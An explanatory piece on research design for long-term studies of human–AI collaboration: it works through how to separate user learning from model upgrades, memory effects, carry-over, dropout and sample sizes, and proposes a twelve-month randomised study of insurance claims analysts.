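It is harder to check that a company doesn't optimise for engagement, because transcripts don't show what the company rewarded in training. The company would have to disclose whether it uses thumbs-up ratings, return visits or time spent as training signals. It could also publish what it decided when a version of its model that people used more turned out to serve them worse.

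The rules on reliance depend on what happens to the user. To find out whether she would endorse her reliance after reflection, someone has to ask her away from the chatbot, once she has learned its downsides. An analyst who is pleased with the reports she writes with a chatbot might answer differently after trying to write one alone. To study emotional reliance, a company could randomly give some users a version that encourages them to turn to friends and family, then compare how much time the two groups spend with other people some months later. Hours of use can't show whether a chatbot makes people lonely, because people who are already lonely may use it more.

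## What would a convincing long-term study look like?

People may do better with AI after a year because they have gained experience or because the model has improved. To separate these effects, a study needs to compare experienced users with newcomers on the same model, and this year's model with last year's among users with similar experience. This requires four success rates. The ones below are invented.

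| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 50% | 62% |
| Experienced user | 56% | 71% |

The success rate is 21 points higher for an experienced user with the new model than for a newcomer with the old one. Write N for newcomers, E for experienced users, 1 for the old model and 2 for the new one. The rise then splits into three parts:

E2 − N1 = (N2 − N1) + (E1 − N1) + (E2 − E1 − N2 + N1) = 12 + 6 + 3

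The new model raises a newcomer's score by 12 points, and experience raises a user's score with the old model by 6. The last 3 points appear only when an experienced user has the new model, perhaps because she has learned to give detailed instructions that the old model couldn't follow. An employer whose staff are all experienced would therefore gain 15 points from the upgrade.

The combination can also be negative, if an update introduces errors where experienced users have learned to trust the old model.

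### Why following one user is not enough

Suppose a researcher follows one analyst for a year, during which the developer replaces the model. The analyst succeeds 50% of the time at the start and 71% at the end. That 21-point gain fits the split of 12, 6 and 3, but it could equally have come entirely from the new model or entirely from the analyst's experience.

Measuring her more often helps only partly. If she reaches 56% just before the upgrade and jumps to 71% just after it, the researcher can attribute 15 points to the upgrade. But no newcomer has tried the new model, so the researcher can't tell how much of that gain depended on her experience. The earlier 6 points may have come from practice at the job, which she would have had without any AI. If she also needs some weeks to get used to the new model, the researcher won't have a clean jump to measure.

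Following a thousand analysts through the same upgrade would make the figures more precise but still wouldn't separate the effects of experience from those of the new model, because both would change together for all of them. Anthropic's comparison of users by tenure avoids this by using data from a single week, but its newcomers and experienced users are different people.

### Rerunning old prompts on a new model

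*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) filled in all four cells for an image generator. Its 1,893 participants had up to 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture by describing it. Each used either DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3, assigned at random. The researchers later ran each group's prompts through both models and scored how closely the resulting images matched the target.

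| Gain in similarity to the target | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Starting point | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The full gain of 0.0164 is about 0.19 standard deviations, and the better model alone accounts for 51% of it. Nearly all the rest came from people writing longer, more descriptive prompts once they saw what DALL-E 3 could do. Those prompts made no detectable difference on DALL-E 2, so most of the benefit of adapting depended on using the new prompts with the better model.

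A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge, which cut the benefit of the better model by 58%. A long-term study therefore has to record how the product changes each prompt as well as which model receives it.

The participants adapted within half an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about a year's experience. Rerunning prompts also works less well for a conversation, because each message depends on the previous answer. But an employer could easily save the opening requests that staff write in their first week and rerun them on later models.

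By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) varied the model but not how much practice people had with it. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were randomly assigned one of 13 models or no model, and had one practice attempt before the main tasks. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. The quality of people's finished work did not improve with newer models, even though the models' own work did. The experiment gave nobody months of practice with a model, so it can't show whether practice would have helped people get more out of the better ones.

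### What each design can separate

| Design | What it can show | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: researchers measure the same people repeatedly | How each person changes | Nothing else that matters changes at the same time |
| Staggered rollout: teams start on different dates | The effect of access, and how it grows with use | Early and late teams would otherwise have progressed alike |
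| Randomised access: chance decides who gets the AI | The average effect of having access | People keep to their group and stay in the study |
| Frozen model: one group keeps the old version | The effect of experience while the model stays the same | Its users don't turn to newer models elsewhere |
| Memory on or off at random | What the stored information adds | The two versions differ in nothing else |
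| Periodic tests without the AI | Whether people's own skill changes | A comparison group without AI takes the same tests |

In Brynjolfsson's study of customer-support agents, managers may have given the assistant to stronger agents first. Assigning start dates at random would prevent this. If the rollout also continued past a change of model, some people would start before the change and others after it, so the study could fill all four cells without a frozen version. Once everyone has started, however, nobody without the assistant is left for comparison.

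*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines *primacy* as growing engagement as people adopt a technology, the opposite of a fading novelty effect. It estimates user learning in Microsoft's experiments with *difference-in-differences*, which measures how the gap between two groups changes over time. If people with an AI finish a report 20 minutes faster than people without it in month 1, and 30 minutes faster in month 6, the estimate of learning is 10 minutes. This works only if the model stays the same between month 1 and month 6.

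In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe a similar problem. They wanted to know whether people who saw worse ads learned to ignore ads. Such learning was small compared with the immediate effect of changing the ads, which also varied over the months. They found it basically impossible to correct for that variation statistically.

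In one advertising experiment, researchers showed two groups different ads for months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from earlier experience. To track learning as it happened, they also showed the new version to a fresh random group each day and compared that group with people who had seen it from the start. A study of AI could likewise give everyone the same model at the end and compare long-standing users with people randomly assigned to start later.

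*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships with one of three versions of a chatbot for five days. One version had no information about the user, one received summaries of their earlier chats, and one received a summary of a survey they had filled in. People came to feel closer to the chatbot and find it more useful over time, at about the same rate in all three groups. A study that tested only a chatbot with memory could have wrongly attributed these changes to memory.

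The same experiment shows how hard it is to vary only one thing. After the first session, people in the memory group were already less willing to take the chatbot's advice, although it had no earlier chats to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suspect the cause was their instructions, which told only the personalised versions to tailor their answers. A cleaner test would use the same instructions for both groups and vary only whether the chatbot had stored notes.

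Studies that test people's unaided performance also need a comparison group that doesn't use AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged news items alone, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Their unaided judgement got worse over the month. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the study had no group without AI, which makes the decline hard to interpret. The participants may just have tired of judging news.

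### Why switching people back and forth fails

Comparing each person's work during a month with the AI to her own work during a month without it is reliable only if the first month doesn't change how she performs in the second. Researchers call such a change *carry-over*.

In a hypothetical example, people succeed at 50% of tasks alone, and using the AI immediately raises their success rate by 10 percentage points. Over a month of use, they also learn enough to add a lasting 4 points.

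| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Apparent benefit of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 60% with AI | 54% without | 6 points |
| AI second | 50% without | 60% with AI | 10 points |

Averaging the two orders gives 8 points, which is less than the true 10 because the AI taught people something. If a month with the AI had instead lowered their skill by 4 points, the people who had it first would have fallen to 46% without it. The average would then be 12 points, so the harm the AI did would make it look more helpful.

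In drug trials, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body before they switch patients to the second. Waiting works less well in studies of AI use, since people don't reliably forget what they have learned, and a lost skill may not return by itself. Keeping each person in one group is safer, but it requires more participants because differences between people no longer cancel out.

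METR had each developer do some tasks with AI and others without it. Comparing the two can measure how much AI helps a developer at that point in her career, but not how months of using AI have changed her, because she brings the same past experience to both kinds of task.

### What to measure, and how often

| Outcome | How to measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The same few questions, asked about each kind of task | After each of the first five sessions, then monthly |
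| Reliance | How often people switch to the AI's right and wrong answers after first answering alone | Monthly, on a small set of tasks |
| Accuracy | Experts grade the work without knowing who used AI | Monthly |
| Time | Software logs, plus time that colleagues spend on corrections | Continuously |
| Checking | How often people open the source documents, and how many planted errors they catch | Logs continuously, planted errors twice a year |
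| Unaided skill | Standard tasks without the AI | At the start, at six months and at twelve |

The study has to measure trust often at first, because monthly measurements would have missed the dip that the usability evaluators showed in their second session. It also has to run long enough to detect patterns other than a steady rise or fall. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that these take at least four weeks to appear.

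None of these outcomes can stand in for the others. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that studies that follow trust and reliance over repeated use have not measured whether people can still reason independently. Moghaddam and Alipour would also compare each session's result with what the person or the AI would achieve alone, whichever is better, because a team could improve every month and still do worse than the AI alone.

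Some effects also shrink after people stop using the AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a trial by Corbett and Tangen in which a personalised AI dialogue at first worked better than both a neutral AI and a textbook refutation. Two months later, its advantage over the textbook refutation was no longer statistically significant. A study should therefore test unaided skill during normal use of the AI and again after a break, such as a week's holiday. If a deficit disappears after the break, it is more likely to have been a temporary drop in effort than a loss of skill.

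Repeated testing teaches people as well. An analyst who takes the same test three times may remember the answers, and one who keeps finding planted errors will start looking for them. Even a test with new questions gives her practice without the AI, which could prevent the loss of skill that researchers are looking for. To measure the effect of testing, they can leave out the middle tests for a randomly chosen part of each group. If the people they tested more often score 5 points higher at the end, the extra tests probably raised their scores by about 5 points.

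Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may also behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Recording every group in the same way makes comparisons between groups fairer, but the analysts may still check more carefully than they would if no one were observing them.

### When people leave, refuse or change their work

| Problem | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People drop out | Pay those who leave to take the final test anyway | Money, and some will still stay away |
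| People refuse to work without AI | Recruit firms that have not introduced it yet, and promise access later | Such firms may be unusual |
| People change which tasks they do | Give everyone the same standard tasks alongside their ordinary work | Standard tasks miss the benefit of choosing tasks well |
| The developer retires the model | Run a model with downloadable weights on the study's own computers | It may be weaker than the products people normally use |

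Dropout can make it unclear which group did better, even when both groups lose the same number of people. Suppose each group starts with 100 people and ends with 80. In the AI group, 60 of the 80 pass an unaided test, and in the other group 56 do, so the AI group seems to be 5 points ahead. If everyone who left the AI group would have failed and everyone who left the other group would have passed, the AI group would be 16 points behind. In the opposite case, it would be 24 points ahead.

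These extremes are unlikely, but the data can't rule them out without more information about the people who left. Persuading half of those people to take the final test would narrow the range from 40 points to 20, which may be a better use of money than recruiting more people at the start.

Some programmers refused to cooperate with METR's second trial, and METR lists several alternative designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay would persuade more people to follow the rules, but would be too short to track months of learning. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding work they wanted to use AI for. Assigning each developer to do all their work either with or without AI would also reduce that problem, but more developers might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

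People in the group without AI may use a chatbot on their own phones, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect. Researchers can ask about this, but they should still compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to. Moving these users into the AI group would bring back the selection effect that randomisation removed.

### How many people it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about this many people in each:

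n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

Here d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's results vary. Suppose the standard deviation of people's success rates is 15 points. Detecting the 6-point effect of experience then takes 98 people per group. If 30% drop out, the study has to start with 98 / 0.7 = 140 per group. If only 43% stayed, as in the Tübingen panel over ten months, it would have to start with 228.

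The 3-point combination is much harder to detect. It depends on four uncertain averages instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed in each group. It is also half the size of the effect of experience, which quadruples that number. Each of the four groups would need 784 people at the end of the study, or 1,120 at the start.

A study needs fewer participants if it measures them well at the start. If people's starting scores have a correlation of 0.6 with their final scores, adjusting for them cuts the required number by 36%. Assigning whole offices instead of individuals raises the required number, because colleagues resemble each other and share tricks. With offices of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 between colleagues, the study would need 1.9 times as many people as it would if it assigned individuals.

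For comparison, Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, using a stricter significance threshold. They lost just under 10% of their participants in five days.

### How few studies come close

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 370 results in these studies, 332 came from a single session and none came from a natural setting. Participants typically did 30 tasks. They received the correct answers as they went along in only ten studies, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed from one task to the next.

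Leaving out feedback may have made the combination of people and AI look worse than it can be. Without feedback, people with AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.17 standard deviations, while with feedback they tended to do better, by 0.12. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies randomised feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

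Research on learning to program is a little closer to the standard. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) covers ten studies of it. Four were experiments, and three lasted more than ten weeks. Three of the ten let the AI group keep using AI in the final exam, so those studies did not measure unaided skill. The combined effect on exam results was 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, which is compatible with modest harm or a substantial benefit.

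Tests without AI are more common in education generally. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* lists 14 experiments that used them. In one, 69 people learning to code took another test a week later. A week is short for judging a skill that someone needs for years. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on people's competence, says most experiments cover short tasks, education or a single occupation. Even the three-month trial with patent lawyers tested unaided reviewing only once.

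### A twelve-month study

The following study would fill in the four cells and also measure memory and unaided skill. Researchers would recruit 840 claims analysts from insurers that have not yet introduced a chatbot and randomly assign each analyst to a group.

| Group | Number at the start | During the year | AI in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 140 | The starting model, without memory | The same |
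| Frozen with memory | 140 | The starting model, with memory | The same |
| Updated | 140 | Each new model, without memory | The newest model |
| Updated with memory | 140 | Each new model, with memory | The newest model |
| Waiting | 280 | No AI | Half get the starting model and half the newest, without memory |

During the year, the waiting group shows how much analysts improve at the job without AI. In the final test, its members are the newcomers, and they get the same one-hour introduction that the other groups had on their first day.

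At the start, after six months and after twelve, everyone assesses a different set of 40 closed claims whose correct outcomes the researchers know, except that a random fifth of each group skips the six-month test. In the final test, analysts assess 20 claims alone and then 20 with the AI. The researchers measure trust, checking and time on the schedule above, and pay people who have left to come back for the final test.

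Comparing the frozen group with the newcomers on the starting model measures the effect of experience. Both groups spent the year assessing claims and use the same model without memory, so they differ only in whether they spent that year working with the AI. Comparing the two halves of the waiting group measures the effect of newer models. The updated group provides the fourth combination, experienced users with a newer model.

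To isolate the AI's adaptation to its user, the researchers take the requests that the frozen group with memory wrote in its first week and run each one twice on the starting model, once with the notes in memory at the end of the year and once without any notes. The wording and the model stay the same, so if experts who don't know which answers are which prefer those with notes, the notes are the reason. The researchers also compare the two frozen groups to see whether better answers led to better decisions.

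| Conclusion | Frozen group against newcomers on the same model | Memory on against memory off |
|---|---|---|
| The user learned | The frozen group does better | No meaningful difference |
| The AI adapted | No meaningful difference | Better answers to the old requests, and better decisions |
| Both | The frozen group does better | Better answers and better decisions |
| Neither | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference |

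With 98 people finishing in each group, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. That would rule out the 6-point gain in the example, but the study could miss a true gain of 2 or 3 points. It is also too small to measure the 3-point combination reliably.

Average results could rise even if the answer is "neither". The newest model may help newcomers as much as everyone else, or the analysts may have become better at assessing claims, which would show up in the waiting group's unaided scores. The unaided scores can also show whether users who became better at using the chatbot lost some of their skill at the job. This has happened if the frozen group does better than newcomers with the AI but worse than the waiting group without it.

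Even if both the person and the AI improved, they may have done so separately. To find out whether they adapted to each other, the researchers switch off the chatbot's memory for the last ten claims in the frozen group with memory. If those analysts then do worse than analysts whose chatbot never had memory, they have probably started leaving out information that the chatbot used to supply.
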